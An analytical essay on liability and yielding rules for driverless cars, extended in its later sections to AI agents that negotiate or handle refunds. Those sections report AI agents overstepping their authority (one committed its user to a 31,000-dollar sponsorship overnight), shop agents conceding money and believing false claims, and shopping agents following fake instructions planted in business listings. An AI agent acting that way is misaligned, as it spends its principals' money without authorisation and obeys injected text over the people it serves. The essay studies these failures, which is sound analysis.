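Suppose the driver at the stop sign faces a fine of 100 and the authorities catch one breach in 10. His expected fine is 10. Adding his expected liability of 0.12 makes 10.12, slightly more than the 10 he loses by waiting, so he waits again. If the authorities caught only one breach in 11, his expected cost would fall to about 9.21 and he would pull out.

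Wittman's principle calls for a larger fine of 300, because each breach costs the car's owner 30 and only one in ten is caught. A fine of 100 would not stop a driver who loses 20 by waiting, although he too would impose a greater cost than he saves. A fine of 300 would stop him, but not someone rushing to a hospital who would lose 50 by waiting, which is the right result if the car has room to stop.

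The example depends on braking being more expensive than waiting, and at many crossings it isn't. A pedestrian gains about 17 cents by skipping a 30-second wait, while the delay costs a single passenger about two cents. Under Wittman's principle, she could pay the two cents and cross. With the bus, she would owe 89 cents, so she would do better to wait. A heavy fine for stepping out in front of a vehicle with one passenger therefore needs a different justification, such as the danger or the value of a signal that settles priority without anyone comparing costs.

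Real fines have been much larger than a few cents. Jaywalking in New York City used to carry a fine of up to $250. A $250 fine would outweigh a gain of 17 cents even if the police ticketed only one breach in 1,400, at least for someone who knew the odds. Most people don't know them, and they are likely to ignore a fine that nobody they know has paid. Even so, a rarely enforced fine is safer than a car that sometimes deliberately doesn't brake, because the car can kill someone.

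### The retreat from jaywalking laws

New York City no longer imposes that fine because it legalized jaywalking in October 2024, after supporters argued that enforcement was often discriminatory (Michigan Public, 2024). Several states had already relaxed their jaywalking laws. Virginia became the first to decriminalize jaywalking in March 2021, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *CA Legislature Approves Ting Bill Repealing State's Jaywalking Laws* (2021). According to Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate*, Virginia police may not stop a pedestrian just for jaywalking, and Nevada no longer treats it as a misdemeanor.

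In California, it is still illegal to cross against a red signal. Since January 1, 2023, however, police may not stop a pedestrian for this unless a reasonably careful person would realize that there is "an immediate danger of a collision", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Pedestrians must still take care for their own safety, so if a car hits a pedestrian who crossed illegally, a jury can presumably count the crossing against her.

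This limit could protect people who exploit driverless cars almost completely. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against her signal 150 feet ahead of a car that can stop in 56 feet. A careful person who knows how well the car brakes might see no immediate danger, in which case an officer could not legally stop her. Courts might instead require officers to assume an ordinary driver, but an attentive human could also stop within 150 feet. The pedestrian escapes both the fine and liability because both depend on danger, and she has caused a delay without much danger.

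California also prohibits the delay itself. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, no pedestrian may "unnecessarily stop or delay traffic" in a crosswalk. This is close to what Wittman had in mind, because it applies whether or not anyone is at risk. But the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2147 Analysis* (2022) lists this rule among those for which police may stop a pedestrian only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. Officers can therefore rarely act on the rule, even though it fits exploitation fairly well.

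The legislature had good reasons for the change, unrelated to driverless cars. The committee's analysis cites 2018 to 2020 figures from four large police and sheriff's departments, in which Black residents were 3 to 4.3 times as likely as white residents to be stopped for jaywalking. Officers could also use a minor offense as a pretext to investigate someone for something else. Supporters of the bill added that most Californians ignored the old rules and crossed wherever it was safe and convenient, which, if true, means the fines weren't deterring many people.

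Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2021 because he feared it would lead to more deaths. He said that 63 percent of the crashes that killed pedestrians over the previous five years involved pedestrians acting against traffic controls or safety laws. It is too early to say whether the narrower law has increased deaths. Santos, Lutzker and Griswold (2026), in *Jaywalking in California*, report that pedestrian deaths across the country reached a 40-year high in 2022, but that was before California's law took effect. They recommend that the state keep tracking enforcement and safety.

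### Cameras and obstruction

Templeton's proposal to use the cars' own recordings to report offenders would work better against drivers than against pedestrians. When a driver runs a stop sign, a recording of the license plate may be enough to identify the car. Catching one offender in ten, as in the stop-sign example, seems achievable for drivers if the authorities are willing to act on a company's recordings. To identify a pedestrian, the authorities would need face recognition unless a witness knows her.

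Using recordings would also avoid the street stops that reformers objected to. California's law limits stops and doesn't mention penalties mailed later. But its supporters wanted to protect people who cross safely from citations as well as stops, so mailing tickets would defeat much of the law's purpose. Enforcement could also remain uneven, since people who live where the cars drive most would appear in far more recordings.

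A narrower offense of repeatedly and deliberately obstructing traffic would be easier to defend than a return to general jaywalking fines. It would apply to drivers as well as pedestrians, but not to someone who crosses an empty street at midnight. Prosecutors could use several recordings of the same person to show intent, which a single crossing rarely proves. The offense would work best if a few aggressive people cause most of the trouble, as some research on drivers suggests. It would do little about a thousand commuters who each step into traffic once a month, because none would do so often enough to be worth prosecuting.

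## Dividing losses between careless humans and the makers of machines

Even reliable cars sometimes hit people, and someone has to bear the loss. When a human driver hits a pedestrian, a jury can ask what he should have done in the last few seconds, but with a driverless car, engineers probably made the important decisions months or years earlier. A court then has to ask whether they should have designed the software better. Talley argues that it makes little sense to ask whether the software itself took due care on the road, because it only carries out responses that its designers settled in advance.

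In 2018, an Uber test car with a human monitor on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Talley notes that the car had one lidar, a laser sensor, while Uber's previous test cars had seven, and that this limited the car's vertical field of view. A court deciding whether that was careless would have to compare the cost of extra sensors with the accidents they would prevent wherever the fleet drives.

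Product liability law deals with such choices. A person hurt by a defective product could once sue only the seller he had dealt with. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916), a wheel collapsed on a car that a man had bought from a dealer, and New York's highest court let him sue Buick. It reasoned that a manufacturer must take care if it knows people other than the buyer will share the danger. A pedestrian can therefore sue a carmaker she has never dealt with.

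Although most states call this liability strict, the usual wording covers only "unreasonably dangerous" products, so courts still have to judge what is reasonable. They tend to hold a manufacturer liable for manufacturing defects, such as a badly cast wheel, however careful it was, but to judge designs by a standard close to negligence. A mistake in software is arguably both a manufacturing defect and a design defect.

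Most states also reduce the award if the victim was careless. In 2019, Talley listed Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina among the states that refused to do this in product cases. In those states, an exploiter hit by a defective car could in principle recover her whole loss.

### How the rule changes the car

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether its cars should slow down for adults standing near the curb. Slowing delays the passenger by four seconds, worth about two cents, and the manufacturer can charge two cents more for a ride without the delay. In every million encounters, slowing prevents one collision with someone who steps out carelessly and would lose $100,000. Slowing therefore prevents an average loss of ten cents per encounter, which is more than the two cents the delay is worth, so the cars should slow.

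| Rule | What the manufacturer pays per encounter if its cars don't slow | Do the cars slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 0 | No |
| Modified comparative negligence, victim 60 percent at fault | 0 | No |
| Pure comparative negligence, victim 90 percent at fault | 1 cent | No |
| Pure comparative negligence, victim 60 percent at fault | 4 cents | Yes |
| Strict liability with no defense for victim fault | 10 cents | Yes |

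The more of the loss a careless victim bears, the more assertive the manufacturer can afford to make its cars. This also affects people who aren't exploiting anyone, because the cars use the same software around children and drunk adults. If a quarter of the victims were small children, whom juries would not blame, the manufacturer would expect to pay at least 2.5 cents per encounter under any of these rules. It would then program its cars to slow down for everyone they couldn't tell apart from a child.

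Strict liability doesn't make cars too timid in this example, because the manufacturer weighs the full cost of a collision against the passenger's time. It could make them too timid on a busy street, where the manufacturer has little reason to consider the delay to a bus behind its car, or if pedestrians became more careless because they knew the manufacturer would pay.

### Talley's model

Talley's model includes the pedestrian's response. Each encounter is a situation drawn at random, and the car's software can handle a share γ of these situations. It prevents every accident in that share at no further cost but does nothing useful in the rest. Each increase in γ costs the manufacturer more than the last. The pedestrian can also take care, and in the basic version of the model she can see whether the software can handle the situation.

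Suppose that a collision costs her 100 and taking care costs her 10. If the software can't cope, the car hits her half the time when she is careless and a tenth of the time when she is careful. Care is then worthwhile, because it reduces the total cost of such a situation from 50 to 20. Let the software cost 0.2γ / (1 − γ) per encounter. The average total cost is

0.2γ / (1 − γ) + 20(1 − γ),

which is lowest, at 3.8, when the software handles 90 percent of situations.

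| Rule | Situations the software handles | Is she careful when it can't cope? | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | Yes | 20 |
| Strict liability, no defense for victim fault | 94 percent | No | 6.1 |
| Strict liability with that defense | 86 percent | Yes | 4.0 |
| Negligence, with a required design level of 90 percent | 90 percent | Yes | 3.8 |

With no liability, the manufacturer has no reason to spend anything on safety. Under strict liability with no defense, the pedestrian gets full compensation whatever she does, so she takes no care. The manufacturer then spends more on software to offset her carelessness. Economists feared that last clear chance would shift the burden in the same way. Like Visscher's model, this analysis assumes that money fully makes up for an injury, so the difference between the rules is probably smaller than in the table.

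If only careful victims can recover damages, the pedestrian takes care. The manufacturer then designs the machine to handle slightly too few situations, because it pays for her injuries but not for the effort she makes to avoid them. Talley would correct this by raising damages from 100 to 200 in this example. That seems awkward under strict liability, since a careful pedestrian would profit from being hit. Under negligence, the manufacturer meets the required design level and nobody collects the extra money. The larger award may still be needed as a threat, because if her care cost more than 30, a manufacturer facing ordinary damages would find it cheaper to fall short of the standard and pay for the accidents.

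Another drawback of strict liability with a defense is that the manufacturer has to pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Human drivers don't have to, because courts judge them by negligence. Talley expects this to discourage people from adopting driverless cars.

For the problem of yielding, the model's most important omission is the burden of braking. The model assumes that software avoids accidents without burdening anyone, so a pedestrian who steps in front of a car that is certain to stop is behaving efficiently, because she saves herself some trouble and inconveniences nobody. This would be true of an empty car with no schedule to keep, but stopping a bus with 40 passengers delays all of them.

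### How careful people should be around driverless cars

The model also shows why the standard of care for pedestrians could rise or fall once they can recognize a driverless car. If a pedestrian can see that the software cannot handle the situation, perhaps because the car has driven into a parade, she should usually be more careful than she would be around a human driver, who could act to avoid her. If she can see that the software is working properly, she needs to take no care.

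People usually can't tell which situations the software can handle, so a pedestrian who recognizes the car has to choose one level of care for every encounter with it. In the example, if the software handles 90 percent of situations, care costs her 10 each time and prevents an average loss of only 4. She should therefore take less care, and the manufacturer should make up for it by raising the share of situations the software handles to 94 percent.

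If people can't tell driverless cars from other cars, they have to choose one level of care for all traffic. The right level of care around human drivers then changes too, even for someone who never meets a driverless car. This is a drawback of leaving driverless cars unlabeled, as some developers prefer, because a court can't expect people to adjust to a difference they can't see.

The argument for relaxing what courts expect of pedestrians again depends on treating the delay from braking as harmless. A court that counted delay as a harm could expect a pedestrian to wait even when the risk of injury was negligible, but it would then be enforcing the traffic signal rather than a duty to avoid accidents.

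### A simulated lawmaker

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models encounters between vehicles as a game with three levels. A lawmaker decides how strict to be with human drivers relative to driverless cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how careful its whole fleet will be, mainly by choosing sensors. Finally, human drivers decide how careful to be in each kind of encounter, knowing whether the other vehicle is driverless.

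When a driverless car and a human driver collide, the human bears the share

(k / h) / (k / h + 1 / a),

where h is the human's level of care, a is the car's, and k is the ratio of the standard for humans to the standard for cars. If the car is twice as careful and the standards are equal, the human bears two-thirds of the loss. If the lawmaker halves k, the human bears half. Unlike negligence law, this formula makes both sides pay something even if both were careful.

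In the simulations with equal standards, human drivers take less care around driverless cars than around each other. As the driverless share of traffic grows to about 70 percent, the manufacturer makes its cars more careful and human drivers become less careful around them. Beyond that share, both trends reverse slightly. The overall crash rate still falls as driverless cars spread, so human carelessness cancels only part of the safety gain. When Di and colleagues made the manufacturer give more weight to crashes, human drivers became even less careful, but the roads became safer. Given these results, a manufacturer has little excuse for building less careful cars to keep humans alert.

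The lawmaker's best policy is to be stricter with humans while most vehicles have human drivers, and stricter with driverless cars once they are the majority. However, this is only slightly better than equal standards, and it slightly raises the crash rate while driverless cars are in the minority. Setting the two standards far apart does more harm. If the standard for humans is only a fifth of the standard for driverless cars, the manufacturer makes its cars very careful and human drivers take advantage of them.

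The exact percentages are not predictions. Di and colleagues chose the cost curves partly to ensure that the game has a single solution. They also fitted the human crash rate to a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, but they calculated that rate as 0.08 instead of 0.008, so their simulated drivers crash about ten times too often.

The model's assumption that people stay equally careful around other human drivers may matter more. A driver who gets used to cutting in front of driverless cars might start doing it to everyone. If so, the model understates the harm from careless driving.

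### If every car is driverless

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers roads with no human drivers, where every accident involves two vehicles. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each must compensate the other, the payments cancel and each is still left with a $25,000 loss, the same as if there were no liability. Because each bears only half of the $50,000 total loss, both have too little reason to buy safer cars or travel less.

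Making manufacturers pay doesn't help, because they pass the cost on to their customers, for example as a charge per mile, while the customers receive compensation for their own losses. Holding manufacturers liable only for negligence would lead them to build safe enough cars, but people would still travel too much. Shavell therefore proposes that whoever is strictly liable pay the state instead of the victim. If A and B each lost $25,000 in a collision, A would bear his own loss and pay the state for B's, so he would take the full $50,000 into account.

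Shavell's model leaves out pedestrians, but he has argued elsewhere that payments to the state could give injurers and victims the right incentives at the same time. In the curb example, the manufacturer would owe the state the full $100,000, so it would make its cars slow down, while a pedestrian who stepped out would bear her own loss and have reason to wait. Ordinary damages can't create both incentives. But an injured child would get nothing from the company whose car hit her, so she would need insurance or public support. And like other rules that apply only after a collision, this one would hardly deter someone who knows the car will stop.

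Other proposals would keep compensating victims. Public Citizen's *Manufacturers’ liability for crashes in automated vehicles* describes a system called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, which would replace driver negligence and product defect law with strict responsibility for manufacturers. Talley's objection would apply if this system paid careless pedestrians in full. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* makes a similar case for a new system and predicts that "wayward bicyclists or darting pedestrians" will become a minor safety concern. Millard-Ball expects more people to step into the road. Both predictions could be right, because if cars brake reliably, most of these encounters will cause delays instead of injuries.

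Guerra and her co-authors propose that the manufacturer pay when the operator and the victim were both careful. This is close to Talley's strict liability with a defense. The rule gives humans a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to prevent the accidents that happen even when humans are. But a manufacturer that owed nothing to careless victims would have less reason to protect them, so the rule would need a separate duty to brake for people already in the road.

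### British law in 2026

Britain has already enacted something like strict liability with a defense. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for damage that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim therefore does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable, including the manufacturer under product liability law.

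The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame, as under comparative negligence. A person in charge of the vehicle gets nothing if the accident happened wholly because they negligently let it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

According to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), these rules still had no practical effect in June 2026 because the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the act.

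The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." The law already uses this benchmark to judge people's driving, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. In June 2026, the minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed in September. One of the draft's five themes is interaction with other road users, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

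This standard governs which vehicles may use the roads, not who pays after a crash. It is also a modest target in some situations, because a machine can react faster than a careful human.

### American law in 2026

American courts still handle these cases under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and suits over fully driverless cars have done little to settle the standard of care. Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* describes several, including one in which the cyclist Jenifer Hanki says that a passenger in a Waymo car opened a door into her path in a San Francisco bicycle lane while a second Waymo was moving into the lane. She is suing Waymo for negligence and strict product liability, partly because its system for warning passengers allegedly failed. No court has ruled on her allegations, but they raise the question of how much a manufacturer must do about passengers who don't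 look before opening a door.

Other cases may never produce a public ruling on fault. In 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a car run by Cruise, another driverless taxi company, and the car ran over her and dragged her. Cruise reached a settlement with her. In July 2026, a California appeals court sent an injured passenger's claim against Cruise to private arbitration because he had accepted the app's terms. Pedestrians haven't accepted such terms, so their claims are more likely to reach a jury.

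The closest decided case involves a car that had a human driver. In 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died and he was badly hurt. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports.

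Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. McGee's carelessness therefore reduced what Tesla owed, but he was Tesla's customer, not the victim. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had sued Tesla for his own injuries, the same split would have left him with nothing in most states. Under California's pure rule, he could still have recovered a third of his losses.

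The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. This was a little under five times Tesla's share of the compensation. According to Talley, the Supreme Court becomes suspicious of punitive awards at around ten times the compensation.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case*. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Both measures are corrective precautions against a customer's negligence, and the verdict suggests that the jury thought Tesla had a duty to take them. The jury did not have to decide how far a car should yield to someone who deliberately steps in front of it.

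Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when a business coalition asked the appeals court to throw out the award. The coalition objected to what it called a duty to adopt non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, manufacturers could defend a design by showing that competitors' cars guarded no better against careless people. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it next session, according to Electrek.

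## Do traffic rules carry over to software agents?

A man writes to an online shop demanding a refund for a $40 coffee grinder. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and according to its records he is 15 days late. He says he will post a bad review and dispute the charge with his bank unless he gets the refund. An AI agent answers the shop's messages and can refund him.

The agent's position is somewhat like the car's at the crossing. The shop has a legitimate claim to the $40, and the customer is contesting it, perhaps because he expects the agent to give in. But nobody's life is at risk, and the agent has days to respond instead of a second.

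### What stands in for the green light

In commerce, a contract term, a booking or a published price can settle who has priority, much as a traffic signal does. The equivalent of a collision is whatever happens when neither side yields.

| Encounter | What gives priority | What yielding costs | What happens if neither side yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer demands a refund after the deadline | The return policy | The shop loses $40 | A dispute, a lost customer, or a refusal that turns out to be wrong |
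| A customer demands a repair slot that someone else booked | The booking | The other customer waits longer | The customer may go elsewhere |
| A seller claims to have a higher offer | Nothing, until the two sides agree on a price | The buyer pays more | No sale |

The queue-jumper is most like a road user who exploits others' willingness to yield. An agent that gives her the slot gives away the time of someone who isn't in the conversation, just as a bus driver who stops for a jaywalker gives away the passengers' time.

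The bluffing seller is the least like a traffic case. Neither side has a right to any particular price before they agree, so his bluff may be dishonest but it doesn't violate anyone's priority. The buyer's agent can also reasonably call the bluff at odds that would be too dangerous for a car holding its speed. Suppose he advertises a used laptop at $450, it is worth $520 to the buyer, and he says someone else has offered $500. If the agent matches that offer, the buyer gains $20. If it holds at $450, she gains $70 if he is bluffing and nothing if he isn't. Holding is better on average if the chance of a bluff is above two in seven, or about 29 percent.

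### A shop that gave too much away

The traffic comparison works best for the late refund, because it is fairly clear who has priority and easy to see the breach. If the agent pays, other customers may hear about it and try the same thing, just as pedestrians may step out in front of cars that always brake.

Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a month. The instructions, quoted in the programmer Willison's *Project Vend*, told the agent to "generate profits." It lost money instead (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). Among other things, employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

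Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving discounts. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, where a discount gave up only part. It denied more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers and approved about eight times as many.

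The shop did start to make money, though its chief executive may have been a hindrance. Anthropic gives more credit to fixed procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Clearer instructions also reduced unwise discounts. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and part of the improvement may have come because customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

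Anthropic suspects that the agents gave in because their training had made them eager to help. They made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." This weakness differs from that of a driverless car, which brakes because hitting someone would be terrible. The shop agents conceded even when refusing would have done almost no harm.

The trial is weaker evidence that concessions invite further demands. Anthropic's employees kept inventing new ways to get things cheaply, but they were testing the system and having fun, and the company didn't run a firmer shop for comparison. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, many Americans took more from a cooperative AI agent than from a cooperative person, which is better evidence that real customers would push too.

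### Giving in and being fooled

An agent may also give something away because it believes a lie, which is a different failure from being too yielding. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the agent would have made the same concession if it had known the truth. An agent that grants a discount because a customer keeps asking knows all the relevant facts, so it is too yielding.

An employee fooled the shop agent during a vote on a name for the new chief executive by claiming that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. The agent believed this without evidence. It later became confused and announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected to run the business. The agent needed to count the votes. Being firmer would not have helped, because it thought it was respecting a vote.

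In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied both problems in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some AI agents shopped for customers, and others represented restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and the customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything.

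In one set of tests, some businesses lied in their descriptions, for example by inventing awards or customer reviews. Others included fake instructions to the shopping agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and the fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

Other tests measured whether the agents would wait to compare offers. They chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to fool, took the first offer every time in some tests. Teaching an agent to recognize lies may therefore do little to stop it from accepting an offer too early.

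Taking the first offer isn't quite yielding, because nobody is contesting a claim, and the customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good. But businesses can learn to exploit it. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business could profit more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices. The study tested 2025 models in an artificial market, and newer models may be less likely to take the first offer.

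### When both sides send an agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. Each employee got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, the agents then haggled over more than 500 items without consulting the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was $12.

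People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did no better. Their items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. This suggests that an agent's skill matters more than how tough its owner tells it to be. However, participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. They were also trading with colleagues, and one participant wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Firm instructions might help more when an agent faces a determined stranger.

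The people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, while those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Like a passenger who loses four seconds, someone whose agent overpays by $2.45 is unlikely to complain, so an agent could yield too much for a long time before its owner found out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

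The strongest reason for a car to brake is that a death can't be undone. If a shop wrongly refuses a refund on Monday, it can usually pay it on Tuesday. The duty to prevent harm is therefore much weaker in most commercial disputes, and an agent can refuse to yield in cases where a car must give way.

There are exceptions. If a pharmacy's agent is withholding insulin over a disputed $15 charge, it should release the insulin and resolve the dispute later, because the patient could die in the meantime.

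Software agents are also easier to exploit on a large scale than driverless cars. Cars in a fleet may all run the same program, but a pedestrian has to stand in front of a car to stop it. Someone who finds the words that get a refund from one copy of a shop's agent can post them online, and they will probably work on every other copy. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and one customer in 100 uses a trick worth $40, the shop loses $4,000 a day. The shop can limit the loss by capping the agent's total daily refunds, but there is no sensible way to cap a car's braking like this.

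Holding firm is also risky, because the parties often disagree about who has priority. A traffic light is red or green, but the 30 days for returning the grinder might start when it was delivered to the customer's door or when he collected it from a neighbor. Consumer law may also give him rights that the return policy omits, especially if the grinder is faulty. An agent that treats every late request as attempted exploitation will refuse some people who are owed the money, and many of them won't argue.

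### Whose money it is

A car that brakes for a jaywalker delays its passenger by a few seconds, but a software agent that gives in to an unjustified demand spends its principal's money. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires an agent to be loyal to the principal and to stay within the authority the principal has given. A clerk who granted every late refund request because he disliked arguments would breach both duties. Loyalty doesn't entitle him to cheat customers, though, and a customer he defrauds can sue.

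A program isn't a legal person and can't owe these duties, but they are a good guide for designers deciding how assertive to make it. The shop agent should concede money when the shop owes it or has said it would rather settle, not just because refusing would be unpleasant.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its authority. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

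Yao compares this arrangement to hiring an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao's central question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared with the agent or a step the agent took without showing him. For cases where an agent departs from its task altogether, Yao draws on the doctrine of frolic and detour, under which an employer may escape liability for what employees do for their own ends. But California's AB 316 prevents companies and users from defending themselves merely by saying that an AI system acted autonomously.

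An agent's unauthorized concession can still bind its principal. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a shop may have to honor its agent's promise if the shop's own conduct gave the customer good reason to believe the agent had authority to make it. Putting an agent in charge of the refund page probably gives that impression. The agent can then commit the shop in a single sentence, whereas a driver who brakes for one pedestrian promises nothing to the next.

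### Limiting a loss without giving up the claim

Contract law has a similar duty to correct for other people's failures. Under a rule called mitigation, someone whose contract partner breaks a promise can't recover losses she could reasonably have avoided. In a 1929 case, a North Carolina county had ordered a bridge and then told the builder to stop work, but the builder finished it anyway and sued. A federal appeals court held that the builder could not recover the cost of the work it did after the county told it to stop.

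The rule doesn't require the wronged party to accept whatever the other side offers. The actress Shirley MacLaine's film studio canceled a musical and offered her a western instead, which she turned down. In 1970, California's highest court ruled that she could still collect her full $750,000 because the western was a different and inferior job.

Suppose a purchasing assistant has ordered office chairs for $5,000, and the seller refuses to ship them without an extra $400 fee that the contract doesn't allow. Another seller has the same chairs for $5,300. The assistant should buy those and claim the $300 difference from the first seller. If it left the office without chairs for a month to punish the first seller, its principal could not expect to recover the cost of the delay.

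The seller who broke the contract has to pay the reasonable cost of working around the breach, which is better than anything the law gives a driver who brakes for a jaywalker. Wittman wanted a similar rule for traffic, under which a driver who pulls out would pay for the other car's braking. An agent can therefore avoid a costly standoff without rewarding the person who caused it. Small claims are again expensive to pursue, and few people would sue over $300, but an online marketplace that holds the seller's money could settle the matter cheaply.

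### What developers tell their models about other people

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It uses "principal" more broadly than agency law does, to cover Anthropic, the business that deploys Claude, and the user who talks to Claude. The man with the grinder would therefore count as a principal, although Claude would usually give the shop's instructions more weight than his.

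When Claude negotiates for a buyer, the seller's side is not its principal. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation." It should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. Agency law expects something close to this of a human negotiator.

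Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they say firm rules work better in some circumstances, such as when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The same reasoning supports setting a fixed return deadline rather than letting an agent reconsider it for every customer with a sympathetic story.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives several examples of customers who want more than they are owed. In one, a shop has told its agent that refunds need an in-store associate's approval, and the agent should explain this to a customer who asks for a refund. In another, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1, and the chatbot should refuse. These cases are easy because the business has made its wishes clear. It would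 be harder to decide what to do about a customer who is probably lying but might be owed the money.

The October 2025 version allowed more bluffing than Anthropic's guidance seems to. By default, a model should not mislead third parties, but explicit instructions could override this. OpenAI warned, however, that using its models to mislead people might violate its usage policies. The model was also not to enforce laws or morality on its own initiative. A shop agent built on it could refuse the refund under the shop's policy, but should not decide on its own to punish the customer for trying.

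OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). One of them is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could support gentler treatment of the person on the other side, but professional norms also allow a buyer's representative to bargain hard. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases.

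These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledged that the company's models did not yet fully behave as intended. Project Vend shows how large the gap can be, since the first shop agent gave money away despite instructions to make a profit.

### The refund under three doctrines

Suppose one in five refused customers disputes the charge, and each dispute costs the shop $60 in fees and staff time, even though the shop wins and keeps the $40. Refusing then costs the shop $12 on average, compared with $40 for paying.

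The no-duty rule supports a refusal, because the shop may expect customers to read its terms and return things on time, and it owes nothing to a man who forgot. But relying on other people can make an agent easier to exploit. If the customer says that the grinder reached him only 20 days ago, an agent that relied on his honesty would pay. Trust would make the agent give in, whereas on the road it lets a driver keep going. The usual exception helps here, because the shop's delivery record gives the agent a reason to doubt the customer.

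The duty to take corrective precautions would require the agent to pay the refund if it gave both sides' losses equal weight, as the Hand formula does. A refund moves $40 from the shop to the customer without destroying any of it, while a refusal wastes an average of $12 on disputes. By the same reasoning, the agent would have to pay anyone who could make a refusal expensive. Negligence law mostly avoids this problem because courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, and the return policy had already settled who would bear this loss.

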